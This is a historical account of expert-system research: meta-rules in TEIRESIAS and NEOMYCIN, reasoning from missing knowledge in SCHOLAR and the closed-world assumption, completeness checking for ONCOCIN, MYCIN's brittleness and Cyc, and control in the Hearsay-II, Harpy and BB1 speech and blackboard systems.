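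TEIRESIAS could also infer what a rule was about. Rule 42, the one for Wendy's, does not mention risk, so in Davis's example the program applies its ordinary rules about risky investments to Rule 42 itself. Food service relies on minimum-wage workers, which makes it sensitive to inflation and therefore somewhat risky. It also relies on foodstuffs, whose fluctuating prices add risk. A stable dividend suggests lower risk. Davis gives a strength for each link but no total. By MYCIN's formulas, the three lines of reasoning have strengths of 0.24, 0.6 and −0.32, which combine to about 0.55, so Rule 42 counts as a high-risk rule.

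The function that looked for mentions of high risk could not distinguish "high risk" from "not high risk." It also could not use facts outside a rule's text, such as how recently someone had changed the rule. Drawing inferences about every rule was slow, though Davis suggested doing most of that between consultations and storing the results.

Meta-rules also recorded the reason for an ordering. MYCIN's builders had sometimes arranged its rule lists by hand, and nothing in the program showed why. In other systems, a programmer might give one group of processes priority 6 and another priority 5 to make the first group run earlier. Someone who later lowered the first group's priority for an unrelated reason could reverse the order without realizing the order mattered. With TEIRESIAS, a user could ask why the program needed information about the economic index, and it would print the meta-rule.

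### Davis's assessment in 1980

Davis acknowledged that meta-rules had seen little use, and he had fully specified only about a dozen. MYCIN was still small enough to run every relevant rule, so the mechanism was somewhat like "a solution looking for a problem." The team also cared more about the medical knowledge needed to reach the right diagnosis than about efficiency. Davis wrote that he could not report on any system large enough for meta-rules to be crucial in guiding it.

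The examples ran in a real expert system, MYCIN, which shows that the mechanism worked. But MYCIN wasn't saturated, so they don't show that it solved saturation. Davis argued that it would mainly by analogy. Large stores of knowledge had succeeded in medicine and other fields, so a large store of knowledge about control might succeed too. But MYCIN's medical knowledge came from years of work with specialists, and nobody had collected anything similar about how to choose among rules. Davis acknowledged that he was offering a framework and that users would have to do the substantial work of filling it in.

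The meta level also had the weaknesses of the object level because it used the same inference method. Anything hard to express as a medical rule would be just as hard to express as a meta-rule. When meta-rules conflicted, the program combined their certainty factors, but Davis doubted that every difference of opinion could be reduced to numbers. The objections to treating related evidence as independent also apply to meta-rules, since two of them may rest on the same consideration.

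Meta-rules also controlled only part of the reasoning. They worked on the current list of rules, so they could not express a plan such as trying one approach five times and then switching to another. They could not control the order of conditions within a rule, which helps determine what the program asks first.

### Why MYCIN's rules were hard to teach from

The next major attempt grew out of GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, built it. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes a session that showed him what was wrong. A student suggested that a patient might have *Neisseria*, a bacterium that can cause meningitis, because the patient was 34 years old. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this, even though MYCIN had a rule that linked *Neisseria*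 to ages 15 to 55.

MYCIN had not yet established that rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion, and GUIDON could not identify age as the medically important condition. In a different rule, being over 17 and an alcoholic suggested *Diplococcus*, but the age condition was there only to keep MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. The rules did not distinguish this use of age to control questioning from its use as medical evidence.

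MYCIN's questions also came in an order that a student could not learn from. In one consultation, a question about alcoholism came four questions before one about removal of the spleen. Both were relevant to *Diplococcus*, but the questions between them were not. The sequence depended on the order in which people had entered the rules.

Clancey got the idea of making strategy explicit from Davis's meta-rules, but he thought they mixed strategy with medical facts, as MYCIN's rules did. In *The Advantages of Abstract Control Knowledge in Expert System Design*, Clancey (1983) objected that a principle such as considering common causes before unusual ones would need a separate meta-rule for each disease. He came to think of a strategy as a whole procedure for conducting a diagnosis.

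In 1980 Clancey and Reed Letsinger began recording Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher. Beckett told students to ask general questions early, and to think about serious causes as well as common ones. Clancey noticed that this advice contained no medical terms. A student who knew the advice but not the causes of a sore throat would at least know to ask which causes were serious.

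### Strategy without medical terms

Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* presented a reorganized and expanded MYCIN that stored medical facts separately from diagnostic strategy. One of its facts is that meningitis is a kind of infection, and one of its meta-rules is to pursue a subtype of the current hypothesis that the program has not yet pursued. Together they take the program from infection to meningitis, and the same meta-rule then takes it to bacterial or viral meningitis. In MYCIN, this strategy appeared only in the order of a rule's conditions, where rule writers put the condition about infection before those about meningitis.

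Another fact is that neurosurgery is a kind of surgery. MYCIN's builders had relied on this when they ordered conditions, so that the program would not ask about neurosurgery if the patient had never had an operation. NEOMYCIN has a general meta-rule that if a broad finding is absent, its subtypes are absent too. NEOMYCIN can also use the fact to conclude that a patient who has had neurosurgery has had surgery. A builder who adds a new disease or type of operation only has to state how it relates to the others, and the existing meta-rules will use that information.

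By 1986 NEOMYCIN had 75 meta-rules, grouped into 29 tasks such as testing a hypothesis, and about 170 relations for stating facts. The meta-rules controlled every question and every inference, so the program no longer needed backward chaining on medical rules. Clancey concluded that MYCIN had used backward chaining in diagnosis only to move from general diseases to specific ones and to screen out needless questions.

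NEOMYCIN also did more monitoring than TEIRESIAS. Its meta-rules could refer to which hypotheses it had already pursued, the certainty it assigned to each, and whether a task had succeeded. A task could take back control if it had met its goal or new information gave a reason to reconsider.

The separation made better explanations possible. When a user asked the reason for a question about seizures, NEOMYCIN could reply that it was testing the hypothesis of meningitis. The explanation program left out uninteresting steps, such as applying a particular rule.

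It also gave a tutoring program a way to interpret what students did. In one of Beckett's classes, students kept asking a patient with a sore throat whether gargling helped and whether it was worse in the morning. *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating a Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy* (Clancey, 1985) gives two possible explanations, and a tutor would want to know which was right. The students may have been right to ask for more detail about the symptom but not known which details were useful, or they may have had no idea what causes sore throats and been hoping for a clue. ODYSSEUS, a related program, listed the possible reasons for each question a student asked. As of 1986, however, its developers were testing it on simulated students, which they made by altering NEOMYCIN's knowledge. The tutoring programs were also unfinished, so the case for using NEOMYCIN in teaching rested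 on what it could represent rather than on how much students learned.

### Whether it diagnosed better

There was little evidence that NEOMYCIN diagnosed better than MYCIN. Clancey wrote that it solved problems "at least as well as" MYCIN, and that its conclusions were reasonably close to MYCIN's on the ten meningitis cases from the blinded evaluation by Yu and colleagues. No outside specialists rated its answers this time. The agreement suggests that Clancey had taken MYCIN's rules apart without making the diagnoses much worse, but it cannot show that they improved.

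NEOMYCIN did have a harder task than MYCIN, which started with the information that the patient had meningitis. NEOMYCIN had to identify meningitis as a possible cause of symptoms such as a headache, alongside migraine, tension headache and brain abscess. It also had to determine when a lumbar puncture would be too dangerous. The ten cases were a poor test of these abilities because all the patients had meningitis. The developers also ran cases with similar initial symptoms and different correct diagnoses, but Clancey gave no scores for them.

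Clancey called the program a sketch. It could not withdraw a conclusion after basing others on it, or handle several interacting diseases. Its explicit strategy did make one flaw easier to find. While working out what a proof of the program's correctness would require, the developers saw that a meta-rule was missing, so the program never considered the broader categories above some of its hypotheses.

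Writing strategy in a readable form could also make a program slow. When the developers rewrote the interpreter as rules in a logic language, the program became about ten times slower and the procedure became too obscure to maintain. They went back to the original interpreter but kept the conditions of the meta-rules in a readable form, which they translated automatically into Lisp, the system's underlying programming language.

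The strategy carried over to another subject. Clancey and Tim Thompson used HERACLES, a general version of NEOMYCIN without the medical knowledge, to build a program that diagnosed faults in sand casting, a way of making metal parts. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey nevertheless regretted calling such strategies "domain-independent" and preferred "domain-general." He also saw a risk in making them too explicit. For example, NEOMYCIN had a simple meta-rule to ask general questions first. A more exact version might apply only when the doctor is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. The program would then need to know how common each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry, and it might not use the strategy in other situations where it would help.

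## How expert systems tried to recognize what they did not know

NEOMYCIN's meta-rules helped it use the facts and rules it had, but a program also needs to detect what it lacks. In the car-repair program, if the driver cannot tell whether the lights come on, a fact is missing. If the tank is empty, the program has no rule for that cause. If the car is electric, the case is outside the program's field, but the program still recommends a new starter motor, as it did for the seized engine, even though electric cars do not have one. Researchers found workable methods for missing facts and for some missing rules, but cases outside the field proved much harder.

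### Missing facts

The simplest policy is to treat a missing fact as false. Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, called this the closed-world assumption. Under it, a program concludes that a statement is false if it cannot prove the statement from what it has stored. *On Reasoning by Default* gives the example of an airline timetable. A traveler who looks in the timetable and finds no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York concludes that there isn't one. The timetable omits routes that Air Canada doesn't fly, such as Vancouver to Moscow, because there are far too many to list.

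Many programs made this assumption without stating it. A program might store the facts that dogs are mammals and that mammals and reptiles are both animate. Asked whether Fido the dog is a reptile, it would look for a chain of links from "dog" to "reptile," find none and answer no. None of its stored facts rules out an animal being both a mammal and a reptile, so the "no" comes from how the program searches.

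Reiter pointed out that the assumption requires perfect knowledge of the subject. If the people who compile the timetable do not know whether Air Canada flies direct from Vancouver to Chicago and leave the route out, readers will conclude that there is no such flight.

In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge* (1975), Collins, Warnock and colleagues had already studied how a program should handle gaps in its knowledge. They worked on SCHOLAR, which taught geography through dialogue. If a complete catalogue of moon rocks lists no basalt, a program can safely say that the astronauts brought none back. But if a geography program with incomplete data has no volcanoes stored for the United States, it should probably say that it doesn't know. SCHOLAR therefore marked the few sets that were complete, such as the countries on Argentina's northern border.

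For other questions, SCHOLAR first looked for a contradiction. It could deny that São Paulo is in Chile because it had stored the city's location as Brazil. This works only if a place has a single location, and people make the same assumption. One person told the researchers that Philadelphia is not in New Jersey because it is in Pennsylvania. But there is also a Philadelphia in Mississippi, and the researchers thought there might well be one in New Jersey.

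If SCHOLAR found no contradiction, it could use what Collins and colleagues called a lack-of-knowledge inference, which reasons that "if it were true, I would know it." To decide whether Guyana produces rubber, the program compared how much it had stored about Guyana's agriculture with how important rubber was in its entries for Peru and Colombia, which do produce it. The more it had on Guyana, and the more important rubber was to the other two, the more confidently it could answer no. The researchers had seen people reason this way. Asked whether any South American country besides Venezuela had oil, one person said "not particularly," apparently because any other big producer would have come to mind. The answer was wrong, since other countries also made money from oil, though less than Venezuela did.

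Probability theory shows when the inference is sound. Let p be the probability that a claim is true before the program searches its memory, and let r be the probability that the claim would be in memory if it were true. Suppose also that the memory contains no false claims. The claim is true but absent with probability p(1 − r), and false and absent with probability 1 − p. So if the search finds nothing:

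P(true, given that it is absent) = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

Suppose a claim has probability p of being true, and a program's memory would contain it with probability r if it were true. If p is 0.5 and r is 0.95, failing to find the claim lowers its probability to about 0.05. If r is only 0.2, the probability falls only to 0.44. Treating a missing claim as false is therefore reliable only when r is close to 1. The closed-world assumption amounts to setting r to 1 for every claim, but r depends on how people filled the memory, and the program usually has no record of that.

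Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, tested whether people take this into account. Fourteen students rated how likely various events were, on a scale from −5 to 5. In one scenario, a niece who knows a lot about birds remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but not a robin, and the students rated how likely it was that she had seen a robin and forgotten. Across all the scenarios, the average rating was 1.26 when the scenario mentioned no failure to remember and −0.78 when it mentioned one. The failure counted for more when the person was an expert (−1.46) than when the person was a novice (−0.10). It also lowered ratings more for memorable events (from 2.39 to −0.97) than for forgettable ones, such as seeing a wren (from 0.12 to −0.59).

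The students had been told who was an expert, but a program, or a person searching their own memory, has to estimate this without being told. Gentner and Collins suspected that people go by how many related items they can recall, which resembles SCHOLAR's method. In a second experiment, they described someone who remembered either two or five similar items. If they were right, failing to remember one more item should have lowered the ratings more when the person remembered five. Instead, it lowered them by 0.63 points when the person remembered five and by 1.32 when the person remembered two. The longer lists may have drawn attention away from the person's memory, and the students were judging someone else's knowledge. Still, the result does not support SCHOLAR's way of estimating how much information it held.

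In the 1980s Robert Moore developed autoepistemic logic, a formal account of how an ideal reasoner draws conclusions from its own beliefs. In his best-known example, a person concludes, "I have no older brother, because if I had one I would know." The first premise is that if I had an older brother, I would believe it, and the second is that I have no such belief. The conclusion follows with certainty, so if the person does have an older brother, the first premise was false. In the formula, the first premise sets r to 1 for this claim, which is reasonable for a claim about one's own brothers but not for one about rubber in Guyana.

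The second premise can also be hard to establish, because a program has to show that the claim does not follow from anything it has stored. *Towards realistic autocognitive inference* argues that this can be arbitrarily difficult or even impossible. People, by contrast, can say almost instantly what they know, as opposed to what they could work out. Giving up the closed-world assumption creates another difficulty. According to *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning*, allowing even the most basic kind of incompleteness in a program's knowledge can make deduction too hard. Builders therefore had a practical reason to keep the assumption even where it was doubtful.

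### Missing rules

TEIRESIAS, Davis's companion program for MYCIN, looked for gaps in new rules by comparing them with old ones. It used simple statistics to build rule models, which summarized which conditions usually appeared in rules on a given topic and which tended to appear together. Davis and Buchanan give an example from the stock market version. An expert who had seen the program give poor advice typed in a new rule: if the client is in the 50 percent tax bracket and follows the market carefully, then invest in high technology (0.8).

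TEIRESIAS compared this with its model of rules about areas of investment, which it had built from six existing rules. It replied, "I hate to criticize, Randy," and pointed out that most rules with those two conditions also mentioned the client's investment experience. It then offered to add the condition that the client had moderate experience. It chose "moderate" because the new rule had to work for the case that had gone wrong, and the client in that case had moderate experience. After each new rule, TEIRESIAS recalculated the relevant models, so its expectations changed as the program grew.

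These expectations could be wrong, since a rule for a rare case may be unusual for good reason, so the expert had to decide whether to accept the suggestion. TEIRESIAS could help complete a rule, but only after the expert had noticed a mistake and seen that the program needed one.

In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (1982), Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described a program that could find whole missing rules before anyone ran a case. They wrote it for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on experimental treatments. The program grouped the rules that set the same value in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one drug combination. For each group, it listed every condition the rules used, made a table of all possible combinations of those conditions, and looked for combinations that no rule covered.

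One table, for the drug Cytoxan, had three conditions: whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. That made eight combinations. A default rule covered the four in which the blood counts were acceptable. Of the other four, one had two rules that gave the same dose, one had two rules that gave different doses, and two had no rule. For each of those two, the checker could propose a rule with the dose left blank for an expert to fill in.

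While building ONCOCIN, the team ran the checker regularly and found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. They also found conflicting and duplicate rules, usually because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong context. When the checker once proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of conditions, the team realized that several yes-or-no questions would work better as a single question with several answers. These examples show that the checker was useful, but not how much it missed, because Suwa and colleagues did not report how many errors it found or how often its proposals were wrong.

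The checker assumed that every combination needed a rule, which is often false. The researchers' examples were pregnant men and alcoholic infants. An expert therefore had to reject the pointless proposals. The method also suited ONCOCIN because its values were certain, so only one row of a table could apply to a patient. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later program that also looked for circular rules, conditions that could never be met and rules that led nowhere.

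The car-repair program shows what such a checker can and cannot find. Two of its rules identify the faulty system in a car that does not start:

| Does the engine turn over? | Does gas reach the carburetor? | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rule 1 |
| No | Yes | Rule 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Rule 4 |
| Yes | No | None |

The last row is the car with an empty tank, so the checker would find that gap. It would miss the seized engine, because no rule mentions that an engine can seize. For a fault in the starting system, the only other condition is whether the lights come on, and Rules 2 and 3 cover both answers, so that table looks complete.

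TEIRESIAS had the same limitation, because it could suggest only conditions that similar rules already used. Combining all of a program's conditions in one large table would not solve this either. A table of twenty yes-or-no conditions would have more than a million rows, but it would still lack a column for any condition that nobody had thought to include.

### Cholera and the edge of MYCIN's field

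John McCarthy, a Stanford researcher who had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense, described a case outside MYCIN's field in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (1984). If a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. McCarthy explained in his 1983 draft, *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, that the damaged intestines lose dangerous amounts of fluid while the antibiotic works.

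MYCIN had no way to represent this danger. It could reason about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not about illness or death. It also did not predict what a treatment would do, so a doctor could not ask what would happen if the patient took penicillin. Certainty factors did not help, because the user had told the program which organism was present.

MYCIN's builders had designed it for blood infections and meningitis, so this test was not entirely fair. McCarthy acknowledged that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhea, and he was unsure whether a program like MYCIN needed common sense of its own. The specialists he consulted disagreed about whether MYCIN was fit to sell to doctors. Some would have accepted it if someone kept its medical knowledge up to date. Others said it was not close to usable because it did not know its own limitations.

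MYCIN did recognize one kind of limit, which was a name outside its vocabulary. Researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and when a user entered a bacterium that was not in the program's vocabulary, it replied "unrecognized response." This is evidence against the claim that a program can report that something is outside its knowledge only if it already represents that thing. MYCIN had no information about the new bacterium and needed only a list of the names it accepted, which was complete by definition. A language model has no such list to check because it accepts any text.

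The claim is more convincing for cholera. MYCIN accepted every part of the input and had rules that produced an answer, so the case looked ordinary. To detect the problem, the program would have needed some representation of fluid loss, or at least a warning attached to cholera. A builder could have added that warning in one line, but only after thinking of cholera. Similarly, a first question about the type of engine would catch the electric car, but the builder would have to foresee electric cars.

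### Brittleness and Cyc

McCarthy called expert systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not recognize their own limitations. Douglas Lenat, of the research consortium MCC in Texas, and Edward Feigenbaum, of Stanford, developed this idea in 1987. Their paper *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* compared an expert system's performance to a high plateau with a sheer drop at the edge. People also do worse outside their field, but their plateau is wider and the slope is gentler because they can fall back on more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can use general knowledge of electronics, draw an analogy to leaks in a water pipe, or turn the device off and on again.

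They imagined a program for skin diseases that examines a rusty ten-year-old car and diagnoses measles. They also described a factory where someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realize the machine can still handle large parts but that small ones may fall through the hole. A typical scheduling program would not represent the base plate in that much detail, so it could not adapt.

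Their remedy was to give programs the knowledge that people take for granted, such as that water flows downhill and that living things get diseases. Lenat's Cyc project had started in 1984 to write this knowledge down. The team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, recording what each writer assumed the reader already knew. From a sentence about using coke to turn ore into metal, for example, they would record that coke and ore must be worth less than metal, and then that commercial products are generally worth more than their materials. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that the job would take fewer than a million frames (structured descriptions of concepts), about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They hoped the program could then learn mostly by reading.

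In a letter about a draft of the paper, McCarthy (1987) objected that adding rules might not be enough. MYCIN had no concept of events happening over time, and he suspected that it would need a new foundation, although its medical rules might still be usable. He also objected that the paper did not explain how a program would combine knowledge about separate subjects. For example, a program might have plenty of information about horses and about parties but nothing that connects them. If someone suggested bringing a horse to a child's birthday party, the program would still have to work out whether the horse suited the children's ages and what to do about frightened children. McCarthy thought this required logic or something equivalent.

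Control is also a problem. A program that falls back on common sense only when its specialized rules fail would not have helped the cholera patient, because MYCIN's rules did not fail. Soar's method of treating a deadlock as a new problem has the same gap, since a confident wrong answer causes no deadlock. To catch such cases, a program has to check its answers against general knowledge even when nothing seems wrong, and decide how much checking is worth the time. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed that a program should monitor its progress and switch strategies, but they regarded this as more knowledge to add and thought no sophisticated new control structure was necessary.

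Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had taken about 100 person-years. The team had written roughly a million common-sense statements by hand, covering about 100,000 general concepts, and Cyc had inferred millions more. This showed that people could write down common sense on a very large scale. But these numbers measure the size of the store, so they don't show that it cured brittleness. A direct test would give an expert system cases from outside its field, with and without access to Cyc, and count how often it gave a wrong answer without warning.

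A later column in Cognitive World put Cyc's size at 15 million items and still described brittleness as a bottleneck to overcome. In his 2019 talk *The Promise and Limitations of AI*, Lenat illustrated the problem with another skin-disease program, which diagnosed measles with 92.71 percent confidence.

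## Blackboard systems and the planning of control, 1971 to 1990

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected added knowledge to handle control, but speech researchers had already met a problem that suggested otherwise. A program interpreting a spoken sentence can use knowledge of sounds, pronunciation, grammar and the subject under discussion, but all of it is unreliable, and there are far more ways to combine it than a computer can try. In 1971 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began a five-year program to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. One of these systems, Hearsay-II at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced the blackboard design.

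### One sentence on the blackboard

In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues trace how the program processes "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", a 2.25-second spoken question to a database of computer science abstracts.

The lowest level of Hearsay-II's blackboard holds measurements of the sound wave. Above it are levels for segments about the size of a single speech sound, then syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. Each entry is a hypothesis, such as that the word "Feldman" occupies a certain stretch of the recording, and has a credibility rating from 0 to 100.

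The knowledge sources are separate programs that never call each other. Each has a condition and an action. When one of them posts or changes a hypothesis, a monitor finds the others registered for that kind of change and puts them in a queue. A scheduler rates each item in the queue and runs the one with the highest priority.

The scheduler rates each action before it runs, using the hypotheses that triggered it and a rough description of what it is likely to post. The rating also depends on the credibility and length of the best existing hypotheses in each part of the sentence, and on how much processing has been done since they appeared. If a promising hypothesis does not soon become part of a larger one, the scheduler lowers its confidence in that hypothesis.

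For the question about Feigenbaum, the early stages run in a fixed order from sound to words. They post 90 words, of which 86 are wrong and four are among the six that the speaker said ("are," "by," "and" and "Feldman"). Another knowledge source looks for neighboring words that the grammar allows together and posts four starting points: "are" at the beginning of the sentence (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75).

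The program then tries to extend these phrases. The grammar allows 292 words after "are," and the program rules out 277 of them by comparing them with the sound. The best of the remaining 15 is "Reddy," rated 85, while the correct word, "any," is rated only 65. Neither rating is high enough for the scheduler to continue at once, so it tries other phrases that look almost as good.

Of the 100 words that could come before "and Feldman," 24 match the sound well enough, and "Feigenbaum" is the best at 80. The scheduler chooses it over "Reddy" despite the lower rating because it is a much longer word. The program finds no acceptable neighbors for "eight" and drops it. It never tries to extend "Shaw and Marvin."

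The program works backward from "Feigenbaum," adding "by" and then "any." It has already built the phrase "are any" from the other end, so it merges the two phrases at "any." After 25 steps it has a complete sentence, rated 85.

Hearsay-II then keeps searching, because a better sentence may still turn up. It discards several dozen hypotheses that are unlikely to lead to one and takes 11 more steps to explore alternatives such as "are Reddy cited by" before it accepts the sentence and turns it into a database query. Hearsay-II used a rule of thumb to choose between acting and thinking further. HWIM, a rival system from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), had a search strategy which guaranteed that the first complete sentence it found was the best it could construct. Erman and colleagues pointed out that such a guarantee may require too much extra searching to be worthwhile.

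### When scheduling helped

The Hearsay-II team tested its control methods, whereas Davis never had the chance to test meta-rules in a saturated system. In one experiment, the team replaced the scheduler with a procedure that ran every triggered knowledge source in rounds, in no particular order. The share of sentences with at least one wrong word rose from 29 to 48 percent, and the program took more than twice as long.

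In another, they compared two control strategies. One started from promising phrases anywhere in the sentence, and the other worked from left to right, starting from single words at the beginning. The first had an error rate of 33 percent, and the second 53 percent. On sentences that both got right, the first took 70 percent as much processing time.

It did so only where the ratings were good enough. An earlier version of Hearsay-II also scheduled its low-level work opportunistically, passing each interesting sound or syllable up to the next level as soon as it appeared. This did more harm than good. Even at the word level, the first pass found only about 75 percent of the words spoken, and a correct word ranked on average between fourth and fifth against about 20 wrong ones for the same stretch of sound. The team went back to a fixed order for the lower levels and searched selectively only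 at the higher levels, where word sequences had more reliable ratings.

The same problem probably explains why researchers at BBN and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) got the opposite result, finding that starting in the middle of a sentence worked less well than some left-to-right methods. They had started from single words, and the Hearsay-II team also got worse results when it tried that. Poor monitoring spoiled a reasonable method of control, as it did for the students in Nelson and Leonesio's experiment, who stopped studying too soon.

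Hearsay-II also monitored its overall progress. Two of its knowledge sources set limits on how many words and word sequences the others could post, and did no speech recognition themselves. If nothing in the queue had a high enough priority, or the best results had not improved over the last several steps, these two sources could raise the limits. The program would then reconsider words it had held back, though this mechanism could not identify why it had been stuck.

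### Harpy and the 1976 comparison

Harpy, a second Carnegie Mellon system, did almost all its planning before anyone spoke. A compiler combined the grammar, the pronunciation of each word and rules about how neighboring words affect each other into one network. Each path through the network represented a permitted sentence as a sequence of sounds. For the 1,011-word task that Hearsay-II also used, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile.

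To recognize a sentence, Harpy matched the recording against the network one sound segment at a time, from left to right. At each step it extended its current paths, updated each path's total match score, and dropped every path whose score was more than a fixed amount worse than the best. This method, called beam search, typically examined about 3 percent of the nodes.

The cutoff also adjusted the amount of searching, because Harpy kept many paths when their scores were similar and few when one was well ahead. Hearsay-II broadened and narrowed its search in much the same way, but it needed a queue, a scheduler and estimates of what each action would do, while Harpy needed one subtraction per path.

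Erman and colleagues report these results from the end of the DARPA program in September 1976. An error here means that the system misunderstood the request, so a wrong word did not count if it left the database query unchanged.

| | Hearsay-II | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,011 words | 1,011 words |
| Test sentences | 22 | 184 |
| Speakers | 1 | 5 |
| Sentences misunderstood | 9% with one grammar, 26% with a less restrictive one | 5% |
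| Computing per second of speech | 85 million instructions | 28 million instructions |

DARPA's target was an error rate below 10 percent for many speakers, and Harpy was the only system that clearly met it. HWIM misunderstood 56 percent of its sentences, and a system from the System Development Corporation misunderstood 76 percent. Their grammars allowed many more words at each point than Harpy's did, so their tasks were harder.

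Harpy and Hearsay-II can be compared unusually closely in some respects, because they had the same task and used identical programs for the first stages of sound processing. The difference in their results therefore arose in the later stages. Erman and colleagues call the results directly comparable and say that the test data were the same, but the figures they reproduce show very different numbers of sentences and speakers. Hearsay-II's 9 percent error rate comes from two errors in 22 sentences, so its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 29 percent. The evidence that Harpy was more accurate with the more restrictive grammar is therefore weak, but its threefold advantage in computing is more convincing.

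Harpy also had advantages unrelated to how it searched. Its rules for how words run together were better, though Hearsay-II's design would have allowed them too. Harpy's designers settled its structure earlier, and because each test run needed less computing, they could debug and tune it far more. Hearsay-II's first complete version, in January 1976, got more than 90 percent of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. The team assembled a substantially different set of knowledge sources that August, a month before the program ended.

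But Harpy's speed was an advantage of its design. Because each path took little computation to follow, Harpy could keep following one through several badly matching sounds. Hearsay-II had to discard possibilities sooner, so it was more likely to lose the right one. It chose its actions carefully partly because each one took a lot of computation.

The 1976 results show that for a small, fixed language, designers could avoid most of the scheduling problem by working out the possibilities in advance. Hearsay-II still needed its scheduler, and did much worse without it. But it also did some of this advance work on a small scale, since the procedure that rated its words was in effect a miniature Harpy with a separate network for each word. Erman and colleagues accepted that this kind of compiling was better once a good procedure for a task was known. They expected Harpy's single network to have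 trouble with more complex kinds of knowledge, and predicted that researchers would increasingly choose blackboards for such problems. In speech recognition, however, the statistical methods that came to dominate after 1980 had more in common with Harpy than with Hearsay-II.

### Control gets its own blackboard

Other researchers soon adapted the design to interpret images, work out protein structures and track ships, but they found Hearsay-II's scheduler awkward. Its builders had chosen its priority settings by watching training runs and kept them fixed during tests. These settings implicitly encoded a strategy, such as waiting for several good phrases before extending any of them. MYCIN's strategy was similarly implicit in the order of its rules.

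Some researchers responded by treating the choice of actions as another problem to solve on a blackboard. Barbara Hayes-Roth and Frederick Hayes-Roth designed a model of how people plan errands. One part of its blackboard held decisions about what to think about next. Hearsay-III, a general-purpose successor to Hearsay-II, used one blackboard for the task and another for scheduling. Barbara Hayes-Roth then developed the idea into BB1, a general system for building blackboard programs, which she described in full in 1985.

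BB1 has a domain blackboard for the task and a control blackboard for the current plan. The plan consists of strategies, which are broad and may have several stages, and focuses, which specify the kinds of action to prefer at the moment. Domain and control knowledge sources put their proposed actions in the same queue. On every cycle, BB1 carries out one action and adds any new actions triggered by the resulting changes. It then rates the whole queue against the current plan and picks the highest-rated action for the next cycle. If an action changes the plan, the ratings change too.

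In *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture*, Johnson and Hayes-Roth trace this through PROTEAN, a BB1 program that worked out the three-dimensional shape of proteins from biochemical constraints. It assembled pieces, such as helices and coils, into a partial arrangement. Its first cycles on a protein called the lac-repressor headpiece went as follows.

| Cycle | What PROTEAN did | Kind of action |
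|---|---|---|
| 0 | Posted the strategy of assembling one arrangement, and a focus that favors control actions | Control |
| 1 | Set the strategy's first stage, defining the arrangement, as the current one | Control |
| 2 | Posted that stage as a strategy of its own | Control |
| 3 | Set the new strategy's first stage, creating the arrangement, as the current one | Control |
| 4 | Posted a focus that prefers actions that create things | Control |
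| 5 | Created an empty arrangement | Domain |
| 6 | Switched off that focus, since it had achieved its purpose | Control |
| 7 | Moved on to the next stage, including all the pieces | Control |
| 8 | Posted a focus that prefers adding pieces | Control |
| 9 onward | Added pieces one at a time | Domain |

PROTEAN spent eight of its first nine cycles on planning. The focus from cycle 0 also made it always prefer control actions when any were available. Without that rule, deciding whether to spend time on control could have led to an endless regress.

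The advantage of a plan on a blackboard is that the program can change it partway through. By cycle 27, PROTEAN gave preference mainly to anchoring helices, which means positioning them relative to a fixed one, and yoking them, which means using the constraints between two helices to narrow down where both can be. Yoking helices 2 and 3 had the highest priority, 196, but could not run because helix 3 had no anchor yet. The scheduler therefore chose the highest-priority action that could run, anchoring helix 2, with a priority of 92.

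This left helix 2 with an unmanageably large number of possible locations. On cycles 28 and 29, PROTEAN posted two new focuses, each from a different control knowledge source. One, triggered by the number of locations, favored actions that would reduce it. The other, triggered by the blocked yoking action, favored any action that would help anchor helix 3. PROTEAN anchored helix 3 on cycle 30 and switched off that focus on cycle 31. It reduced helix 2's locations on cycle 32 and switched off the other focus on cycle 33. On cycle 34 it finally yoked the two helices.

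PROTEAN therefore combined planning in advance, reacting to unexpected trouble and reasoning backward from a goal. According to Johnson and Hayes-Roth, Hearsay-II had combined similar methods, but its builders had designed each one specifically for speech. BB1 provided general versions, although one of its two mechanisms for reasoning backward from a goal was still only a design in 1987. That mechanism was for cases where the plan called for a kind of action but no suitable action was ready to run.

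### Whether the planning paid for itself

Four of the seven cycles from 28 to 34 were control cycles, and BB1 also had to rate the queue on every cycle. The planning saved time overall only if the wasted work it prevented on the protein would have taken longer than the control cycles and the rating.

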